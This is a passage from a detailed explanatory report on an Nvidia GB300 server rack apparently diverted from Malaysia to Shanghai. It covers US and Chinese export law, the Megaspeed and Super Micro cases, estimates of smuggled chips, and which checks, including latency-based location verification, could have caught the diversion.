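The rule also applies to lenders, because it covers anyone who finances an item. BIS warned banks about this in October 2024 guidance. Shanghai Innovation Bank had the serial number, but prosecutors would have to show that a loan officer knew what the rack was and understood that the export must have been illegal. The leasing firm in Kezhan's deal may have faced more legal risk than the bank, because it may have bought the GB200 server instead of only lending against it.

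The United States would struggle to punish anyone in Shanghai, because it has no extradition treaty with China. US officials can still put a company on the Entity List, or charge people and wait for them to travel. The Malaysian buyer and Gigabyte are easier to punish, because both need to keep buying American technology.

### The position under Chinese law

Lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that companies could legally buy and sell restricted Nvidia chips inside China as long as someone had paid the import duties. Since 2021, China's commerce ministry has had the power to order companies not to obey foreign laws it considers unjustified.

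The two legal systems therefore conflict. If a dealer in Shenzhen sells a smuggled rack to a company in Shanghai, the sale is an in-country transfer that needs a licence from Washington under US rules, while China, on the lawyers' reading, treats it as an ordinary computer sale.

Whether the importer paid the taxes due still matters. Computers generally enter China free of customs duty, but the importer owes 13 per cent value-added tax, or about $520,000 on a $4 million rack. An importer who described the rack as a cheap used server to avoid that tax would also be smuggling under Chinese law. The person who brought the rack in may therefore have committed an offence in both countries. If Shuoyao bought it afterwards in good faith, the company committed no offence in China.

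It is less certain that the lawyers' advice still holds in every respect. In the autumn of 2025 news organisations reported that Chinese customs had stepped up inspections of Nvidia chips, and that officials had told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. The main aim was to help China's own chipmakers. Such instructions could make a foreign rack unwelcome at a particular site, but they are not a general ban on owning one. Dealers in Shenzhen were still quoting prices for Blackwell servers to a business magazine in October 2026, and a Shanghai bank recorded its claim on the GB300 rack in a public register the following month. Neither would have been likely if possession were clearly a crime.

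### Megaspeed's Entity List entry

The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed four days before Bloomberg's report. The listing concerns the company's future purchases and is not an official finding about the rack.

Reports disagree on when the restrictions on Megaspeed began, but 23 November is the best date. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule at length, says BIS filed it that day for publication in the Federal Register on 25 November. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the rule applied from the day of filing. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported the news on Fox Business just before 5 p.m. in Washington on the 23rd, when it was already the 24th in Singapore. Deutscher (2026), in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen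 Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*, wrote on the 24th that the Commerce Department had acted that day.

The rule covers seven companies: three in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. The stated reason is a "significant risk" that they are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced computing products. This standard is much lower than proof, and the government can add a company because of what it may become involved in, as BIS (2025) set out in an earlier listing. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides which companies to add, and the companies get no hearing beforehand.

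The licence requirement covers every item under US export jurisdiction, and officials will presume that they should refuse applications. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

Deutscher reports that the department's listing omits a clause that usually extends such restrictions to more foreign-made hardware, including lower-end graphics cards. Megaspeed still needs a licence for Nvidia's latest chips, so the omission does not affect products like the GB300.

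The listing cannot make a 2025 shipment illegal retroactively. Even if Gigabyte's customer was a Megaspeed subsidiary, the sale took place about a year before the restrictions began. Neither Shuoyao nor Kezhan is among the seven listed companies, and the rule does not identify any site where diverted chips ended up.

### The Justice Department's inquiry

Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States. On 17 November 2026, ten days before Bloomberg reported on the rack, the two departments involved took the unusual step of describing the case publicly in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

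The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal case.

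In late 2025, after the "no sell" decision, Nvidia's spokesperson was still telling reporters that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia's checks had found no diversion. Those statements could still be true, since a company might stop selling to a customer as a precaution during an investigation. But Nvidia was publicly defending a business it had already decided not to supply. The decision makes the Blackwell shipment that reached Megaspeed in November 2025 harder to explain, unless a server assembler was completing an older order.

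The Justice Department announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The department did not mention the Yangtze River Delta Project. Investigators may have since added the rack to the case, but on 30 November Gigabyte said no US official had contacted it. According to Deutscher, the department has said it has not concluded whether Alice Huang is a spy.

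### The Super Micro charges

A case prosecutors brought in March 2026 gives a good idea of the evidence they would need. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses three people of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

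According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company ordered the servers under the pretence that they were for its own use, and its executives helped prepare false documents to support this. Super Micro shipped the machines to Taiwan and then on to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

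The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies and their boxes.

Finding a cabinet in Malaysia with the right label would not prove that the GB300 rack had never left, because the label could have been moved to another cabinet. An inspector would also need to switch the machine on.

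AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

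The alleged route in the Super Micro case resembles the one the rack may have taken, with a server assembler, a buyer in Southeast Asia and a destination in China. Prosecutors in that case cite false end-user documents, video of the cover-up, and encrypted messages about quantities and delivery addresses, all of which bear on what the defendants knew. But the public evidence on the GB300 rack consists only of a bank's filing and Gigabyte's account of one sale, which is enough to open an investigation but not to convict anyone.

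In the Super Micro case, prosecutors were able to add a count of conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States because many of the servers came from US factories. That count would be hard to use if Gigabyte built the rack in Taiwan, and prosecutors would have to rely mainly on the re-export and knowledge rules.

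## How much restricted hardware the records show

The financing records list roughly 800 to 950 separate machines. There is good evidence that about 400 of them had export-restricted chips, although a server with H200s may be lawful if it arrived after December 2025. That is a lot of hardware for one circle of companies, but only about 1 per cent of what analysts think smugglers have moved into China.

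### The three counts

| Newsroom | Machines counted | Chips, at eight per ordinary server | What it established about the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | One GB300 rack, one GB200 server, 32 H200 servers | 332 to 400 | The rack's model by serial number, the rest by description |
| The New York Times | Nearly 400 servers, 28 of them Blackwell and most of the others H100 or H200 | About 3,200 | Chip generation, by serial number |
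| Reuters | Up to 764 servers and modules | Up to about 6,100 | Not whether any were restricted |

Bloomberg's range depends on whether the GB200 server is a single tray with four chips or a full rack with 72.

The largest count, Reuters's 764 machines, is also the least informative about export controls. According to The Korea Times, the machines come from two borrowers. Century Litong leased up to 512 servers in 2024, and Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 modules to Ping An Bank in April 2026. The headline value of $270 million seems to combine the leased servers' declared value of $200 million with the $70 million that the bank lent against the modules. The modules may have been worth more than the loan. The records also list $31 million of networking equipment.

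The "up to" 512 servers that Reuters reported may include one batch counted twice. One of Century Litong's leases covered 128 servers at up to $450,000 each, or up to $57.6 million in total. Another covered 128 servers worth $57 million. These could be two orders from the same supplier at the same price, or one batch that the company financed twice, in which case the total would be 384 servers.

Adding the three newsrooms' totals gives about 1,200 machines, but this is too high because some borrowers appear in more than one count. The Straits Times names Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng as the companies that received the Hopper servers in the Times's count, so Wuhu's 252 modules are probably in both the Times's total and Reuters's.

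If all 252 are in both, about 120 of the Times's Hopper servers went to Longjie Yaoteng. Longjie Yaoteng may be the Shanghai Longjie that, according to Faisal's summary of Bloomberg's report, borrowed about $29 million against Hopper servers. If so, it would have borrowed about $240,000 per server, not far from the $278,000 per module that Wuhu borrowed. The comparison is inexact because some of Longjie's servers were Dell machines and the Times checked only Super Micro's and Gigabyte's records.

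The total falls to about 950 without the Wuhu duplicates, and to just over 800 if Century Litong's two batches of 128 are also one batch counted twice.

The total also depends on what Wuhu's modules were. Given the size of the loan, they were probably eight-chip boards. If they were single chips, Reuters's maximum would drop from about 6,100 chips to 4,350.

### The 28 Blackwell servers

Each of the 18 trays in a GB300 NVL72 is itself a computer, and OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's product page, describes the rack as 18 such units joined into one large machine. A borrower that listed the trays separately could therefore record one rack as 18 "servers".

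If the 28 Blackwell servers the Times reported were trays, they would hold 112 chips, or about a rack and a half. Ordinary eight-chip servers would hold 224. Full racks would hold 2,016 and cost more than $100 million at about $4 million each, which the Times would surely have mentioned.

The records most likely refer to eight-chip servers, which Super Micro and Gigabyte both sell. A rack holds 18 trays, so 28 trays would fill one rack and leave ten that would be little use without a second.

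The 28 Blackwell servers are probably not in Shanghai either. The Hopper servers in the Times's count went to the Shanghai and Anhui companies, so the Blackwell servers seem to have gone to the company in Inner Mongolia. If so, they don't include Bloomberg's GB300 rack, and the two Blackwell findings can be added together. Even if the 28 were only trays, they would contain more Blackwell chips than that rack, which got most of the attention.

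### Equipment missing from the registry

The registry omits servers that a company bought with its own cash or whose lender never registered a claim. These companies therefore own at least as many servers as it counts, as long as the borrowers told the truth and nobody registered the same machine twice.

The share of restricted chips in the records doesn't indicate their share in the building. An owner worried about the US government could have borrowed against its lawful servers and paid cash for the smuggled ones. It could also have borrowed against the smuggled servers and paid cash for the lawful ones, because smuggled Blackwell machines were worth so much in 2026 that leaving them unpledged would have tied up a lot of money.

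Reporters also found only what they searched for. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes filings with no obvious connection to Alice Huang, in which the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

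Adding the counts together does not give a total for the Yangtze River Delta Project, because only four of Century Litong's five leases listed equipment there and the documents for Wuhu's modules give no location.

The networking inventory provides a rough check on the site's size. At one ConnectX-7 card per graphics processor, the 10,000 or more cards at the Shanghai facility would be enough for about 1,250 eight-chip servers. AsiaOne also reports 730 BlueField-3 units, a more elaborate network card. Hopper clusters tend to have one or two of these per server, which would imply 365 to 730 servers. The estimates differ, perhaps because some of the cards were spares or belonged to storage machines. The higher estimate is more than twice the number of servers in Century Litong's leases.

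Press reports say the complex is planned to hold 800,000 servers, but these can't be AI servers. An eight-chip Hopper server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 800,000 of them would need 8 gigawatts. That is a third of the 24 gigawatts that *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates for all of China's data centres. The project's $6.3 billion budget is also too small, at less than $8,000 per server including the buildings.

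### What one rack can compute

Nvidia's specification for the GB300 NVL72 gives a 16-bit peak of 360 petaFLOPS. Like the H100's peak figure, this applies only with sparsity. The cloud company Verda lists 180 petaFLOPS without sparsity, or 2.5 per chip, which is the better figure for training.

No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of the peak, a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the rack performs 7.2 × 10^16 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 44 years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak, would cut this to 22 years.

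The threshold of 10^26 operations is useful because Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That statement covers reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less". A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

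The table applies the same method to the other hardware in the records. It assumes that the Times's Blackwell servers have eight chips each and that all of Century Litong's servers contain Hopper chips, which Reuters could not establish.

| Hardware | 16-bit peak, petaFLOPS | Time for 10^26 operations at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| One GB300 rack | 180 | 44 years |
| The Times's 28 Blackwell servers | About 500 | 16 years |
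| All of the Times's servers | About 3,400 | 2.3 years |
| All 950 or so machines in the records | About 7,900 | 1 year |

The estimates in the bottom two rows are optimistic because the machines are spread over several regions, and a developer could not easily run them as one cluster. Finishing in 90 days would take about 180 GB300 racks, or nearly 13,000 chips.

Nobody is going to train a leading model from scratch on the Shanghai rack, but it could still be valuable for running existing models, which is what Nvidia mainly advertises it for. Its graphics chips have 20 terabytes of memory in total, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte in 8-bit form. A company could use the rack to serve a large model to many customers, adapt one to a particular task, or learn how the hardware behaves before buying more.

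### Estimates of all smuggled chips

Analysts who add up chips of different generations usually convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. By this measure, the GB300 rack equals about 180 H100s, and all the machines in the records together equal about 8,000.

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The GB300 rack is equivalent to about 1/3,600 of the central estimate.

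Epoch AI's published figure is a weighted blend of two estimates. On the export side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for possibly false allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and allowed for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gave about 700,000.

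The export-side figure depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch AI's median guess is that about 25 per cent of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are reasonable comparisons, but nobody knows whether investigators catch chip smugglers about as often.

Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on 50,000 chips that Nvidia had failed to locate, and it now looks less certain than it did in April. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and says it identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility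 that none of the missing chips went to China, so removing them would lower its estimate by less than the full 111,000.

More recently, however, two people who know Alice Huang told the technology publication The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion, according to Grunewald. She has not been available for comment, and it is unclear how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the claim is right, the shipments equal about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central count for 2024 and 2025. The financing records contain only about 7,000 chips, too few to confirm or rule out a figure of this size.

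Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's central figure is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which is probably one of these figures.

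Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since an exporter has to hide the destination from Malaysian officials, while the importer may have no reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials. Differences in how the two countries classify and value goods could also explain some of it.

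*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It could be nearer 2 million if most of the chips are Blackwell, which performs more computation per watt. The estimate is well above Epoch AI's central figure, but it also includes chips that arrived in 2026.

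China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers can take that route too, so Nanos and colleagues overstate the case when they call the public trade data "infallible". Price is better evidence, because servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary machine.

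A high price still doesn't show that a server was banned. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Trump allowed their sale. In eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, they would be worth about $2 billion. Lawful H200 sales could therefore account for up to a fifth of the $11 billion or more that Nanos and colleagues find in the 2026 trade data.

China's total computing power is uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, of which the GB300 rack would be one part in 10,000. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the total at the central estimate, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent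 abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of the AI computing power China uses.

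## Which checks could have caught the diversion

If the rack did leave Malaysia, the only check known to have worked is a search of Chinese loan filings, which journalists carried out about a year after the sale. Software that reports a chip's location would have had the best chance of detecting the move sooner, but nobody required it when Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025.

### Vetting the buyer

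Gigabyte relied partly on the customer's written promise not to divert the machine, which a dishonest buyer could easily sign. A seller learns more by asking for something that is hard to produce, and for a GB300 NVL72 the obvious choice is proof that the buyer has somewhere to run it. The rack draws well over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so a seller could ask for the address and a letter from the data centre confirming that the space was ready. That would probably have exposed a reseller with nowhere to put the machine, but not a genuine cloud company that decided to sell its rack months later, when Chinese prices had risen.

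Nvidia could have vetted the buyer too, although it was not the seller. On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to be shipped. The report relied on three unnamed people, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the report is right, Nvidia can block a sale that another company has already agreed. It could use this power more selectively, by refusing to let server assemblers ship until they name the final customer.

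A halt like this would have stopped the Malaysian sale, but only by stopping all the lawful ones as well.

Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. The summary of *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". The limit is meant for companies that rent computing power to Chinese clients. It would have been nearly useless here, because a company with no Chinese clients can still sell a rack to a middleman.

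### Licence conditions and the November rule

An export licence can carry conditions, such as keeping the machine at a named address or asking permission before reselling it. These conditions give officials an address to visit and a clear breach to punish, though they can't physically stop anyone from moving the rack. Gigabyte says it had an export licence. If that licence was American, this check was in place and failed. If it was only Taiwanese, US officials may never have looked at the sale.

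The sale would now need to be reviewed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Nvidia's reported halt covers all of these countries except Brazil, and may be only a pause while the company works out how to comply.

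The better-known part of the rule deals with renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

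"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure also used to classify chips as advanced. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A GB300 NVL72 scores a little over 4 million, so a Chinese company could rent two in Malaysia without exceeding the limit, but not three. The limit is equivalent to about 95 older eight-chip H100 servers.

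None of this would have kept the rack out of Shanghai, where a US licence was already required. The restriction on renting could even make smuggling more attractive, because Chinese companies that lose access to chips abroad have more reason to pay for chips at home. Chinese asking prices for B300 servers kept rising through the autumn, but they had been climbing for months before the rule, so the rule is only one possible reason.

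### Inspection after delivery

Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be. It has done this at Megaspeed, but a buyer of one sample rack from another company is much less likely to get a visit. The US government has few people to send. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security pointed out that the Commerce Department had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

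A visit would also have had to come at the right time. An inspection in February 2026 would have caught the diversion if the rack went straight to China, but not if the customer used it legitimately for the first half of the year and sold it when prices rose.

Gigabyte believes it sent the same customer more equipment in small quantities after the first rack. Before each new shipment, it could have asked to see that rack running. Suppliers normally want to know how a sample is performing, so the request would not have been unusual. Gigabyte asked for proof of the rack's location only after Bloomberg's report.

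### How location software works

Nvidia's tool for checking location, Fleet Intelligence, combines telemetry with latency measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Telemetry is the data a server sends about itself, and latency is the time a message takes to travel between the server and another computer.

Latency can be used to put an upper limit on a chip's distance because no signal travels faster than light. In a typical design, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the reply is not a recording.

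Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. The table gives the fastest possible reply to a computer in Kuala Lumpur, assuming a straight cable.

| Location of the chip | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Fastest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 310 km | 3 milliseconds |
| Jakarta | 1,180 km | 12 milliseconds |
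| Hong Kong | 2,520 km | 25 milliseconds |
| Shanghai | 3,750 km | 37 milliseconds |

If a properly signed reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,000 km from Kuala Lumpur and can't be in Shanghai. Real replies take longer than the table suggests, because cables follow indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply may therefore only mean a bad connection, though a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby. Measurements from several places narrow down the chip's location.

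This is far less precise than the map on a phone. It can't identify a building, and it may not distinguish a data centre in southern Malaysia from one across the water in Singapore. Enforcing export controls often doesn't require that precision. Malaysia and Shanghai are so far apart that even a crude measurement would distinguish them, provided a computer near the chip does the timing.

The method needs the owner's cooperation, because someone has to install the software, keep the machine connected and let it send reports. A rack that is in storage, under repair or on a network isolated for security reasons gives no reading, and many such racks are lawful. A missing reading is a reason to ask the owner about it, but is not enough to accuse anyone of smuggling.

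### Would it have caught this rack?

If the rack had been sending location readings from Malaysia, moving it would have interrupted them or produced a reading that no longer placed it in the country. Someone could then have called the customer within days. Gigabyte instead learned of the problem from a reporter about a year after the shipment.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated its location feature but had not yet released it, and that customers would be able to choose whether to install it. The Malaysian customer therefore had no obligation to use it when the rack arrived.

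Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement might not cover Gigabyte's customer even today. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, unlike a general cloud company such as Amazon. The New York Times described the requirement as covering overseas chip buyers, which is broader than Nvidia's wording. If Gigabyte's customer is a small cloud company, the requirement should apply to it. If it is a reseller, which fits the known facts at least as well, the requirement may not cover it, even though resellers are an obvious weak point.

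Coverage is still small. Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but Megaspeed alone imported 136,000, according to customs data.

Location software could also help an honest customer. If the rack never left Malaysia, a signed reply from its chips, timed from Kuala Lumpur, would be strong evidence in the customer's favour and harder to dispute than a photograph of a label.

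### Objections to tracking

Nvidia used to argue against building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and that it would damage trust in American technology. This is a good argument against kill switches, but it is weaker against a location check, which only requires a chip to sign a number and can't turn it off.

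Reber also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence began as the latter. In November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for one group of customers. The New York Times called this a major shift in how the company approaches export restrictions, which is accurate for those customers.

Buyers have their own reasons to be wary, because Fleet Intelligence also monitors the machines' health and so can collect more data than a location check needs. A cloud company may not want an American supplier to see how busy its chips are, particularly if the US government could demand the data. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

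*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can read the code to see what data it sends. Nvidia could reassure them further by separating the location check from the health monitoring and requiring only the location check.

The objection about lawful buyers applies more to the licence requirement and the shipment halt than to the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he supported extra safeguards against bad buyers, and said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved.

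His position suggests a reasonable bargain, in which buyers who agree to location checks get licences faster. Installing free software burdens an honest company much less than waiting indefinitely for servers it has ordered. Washington would have to offer the faster approval, though, since Nvidia can't issue export licences.

### Warranty and service records

A complex machine like a GB300 NVL72 will probably need spare parts and software updates. If the owner asks Gigabyte or Nvidia for help, the company can compare the address on the request with the one in its sales records. This check takes almost no extra work because the records already exist.

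But the owner of a diverted rack is likely to avoid both companies, and no report says that Shuoyao asked either for support. Manufacturers' public warranty pages might provide a weaker clue. If a website logs its visitors, a search from Shanghai for a rack sold to Malaysia would stand out. However, the person searching may be a prospective buyer, a banker or a journalist who is nowhere near the machine, so the search would justify little more than an email to the customer.

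### Searches of Chinese filings

The US government could have searched the collateral registry itself, but it would have needed company names. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had good reason to compile a list of companies linked to Alice Huang and her family.

An earlier search might have found Shanghai Kezhan's GB200 server, which appeared in a financing deal in late 2025. It would not have found the GB300 rack, because the documents describing that rack date from November 2026. If the leasing firm registered its claim promptly, officials could have learned of possible Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project most of a year before Bloomberg did. It is not publicly known whether any US agency ran such a search.

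The Commerce Department could also collect serial numbers from Chinese filings each month and ask Gigabyte, Super Micro and Dell where they had shipped those machines. Gigabyte took only three days after Bloomberg's report to announce its match.

Searching the collateral registry would find only machines that someone had borrowed against, and only after they had reached China. It may not work for long, because the authorities could restrict access to the registry. In 2023 Wind, a large Chinese financial data company, cut off some foreign clients' access to corporate records. Still, a search costs so little that it would be worth doing even if it found only a few racks a year.

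### Tracking bills and the hearings

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted. The bill was not law when Gigabyte shipped the rack from Taiwan. Even if it had become law on the day Cotton introduced it, the deadline would have fallen in early November 2025, weeks before the shipment.

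Unlike Nvidia's new policy, a law of this kind would apply to other chip designers and to buyers that are not neoclouds, and Nvidia could not drop it when political pressure eased. In its November announcement, Nvidia backed legislation to give the new remote access rules a firmer legal basis. On smuggling, it said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration.

A day before the House interview, Nvidia announced a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The board had already set up a committee to oversee export compliance. The direct line to the board is probably the most useful feature of the post, because Jensen Huang had a relationship with a former executive of a major customer. An officer who reported only to him would have been badly placed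 to question that customer.

On 1 December two House committees, Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on China, questioned Huang in private. In a five-page written statement he argued against tighter export controls but accepted that "national security must set the boundaries" and that not every sale should go ahead.

Leading Republicans were not satisfied with Jensen Huang's testimony. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) takes its headline from the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. "Willful blindness" echoes the legal test for knowledge, but the chairman was making a political criticism, and prosecutors have not accused Jensen Huang of anything like that. Huang's defence is that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. The strength of that defence depends on how hard Nvidia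 looked, and regular location readings would make it much harder for a supplier to remain honestly unaware.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang in public two days later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He cited reports of smuggling through intermediaries in third countries and of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify chip sales to China and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk. Huang maintains that Nvidia has followed the law.

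Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and records related to the inquiry, however tangential. This demand could matter more for the rack than anything in the opening speeches, because Nvidia may hold component, repair and software records for the machine.
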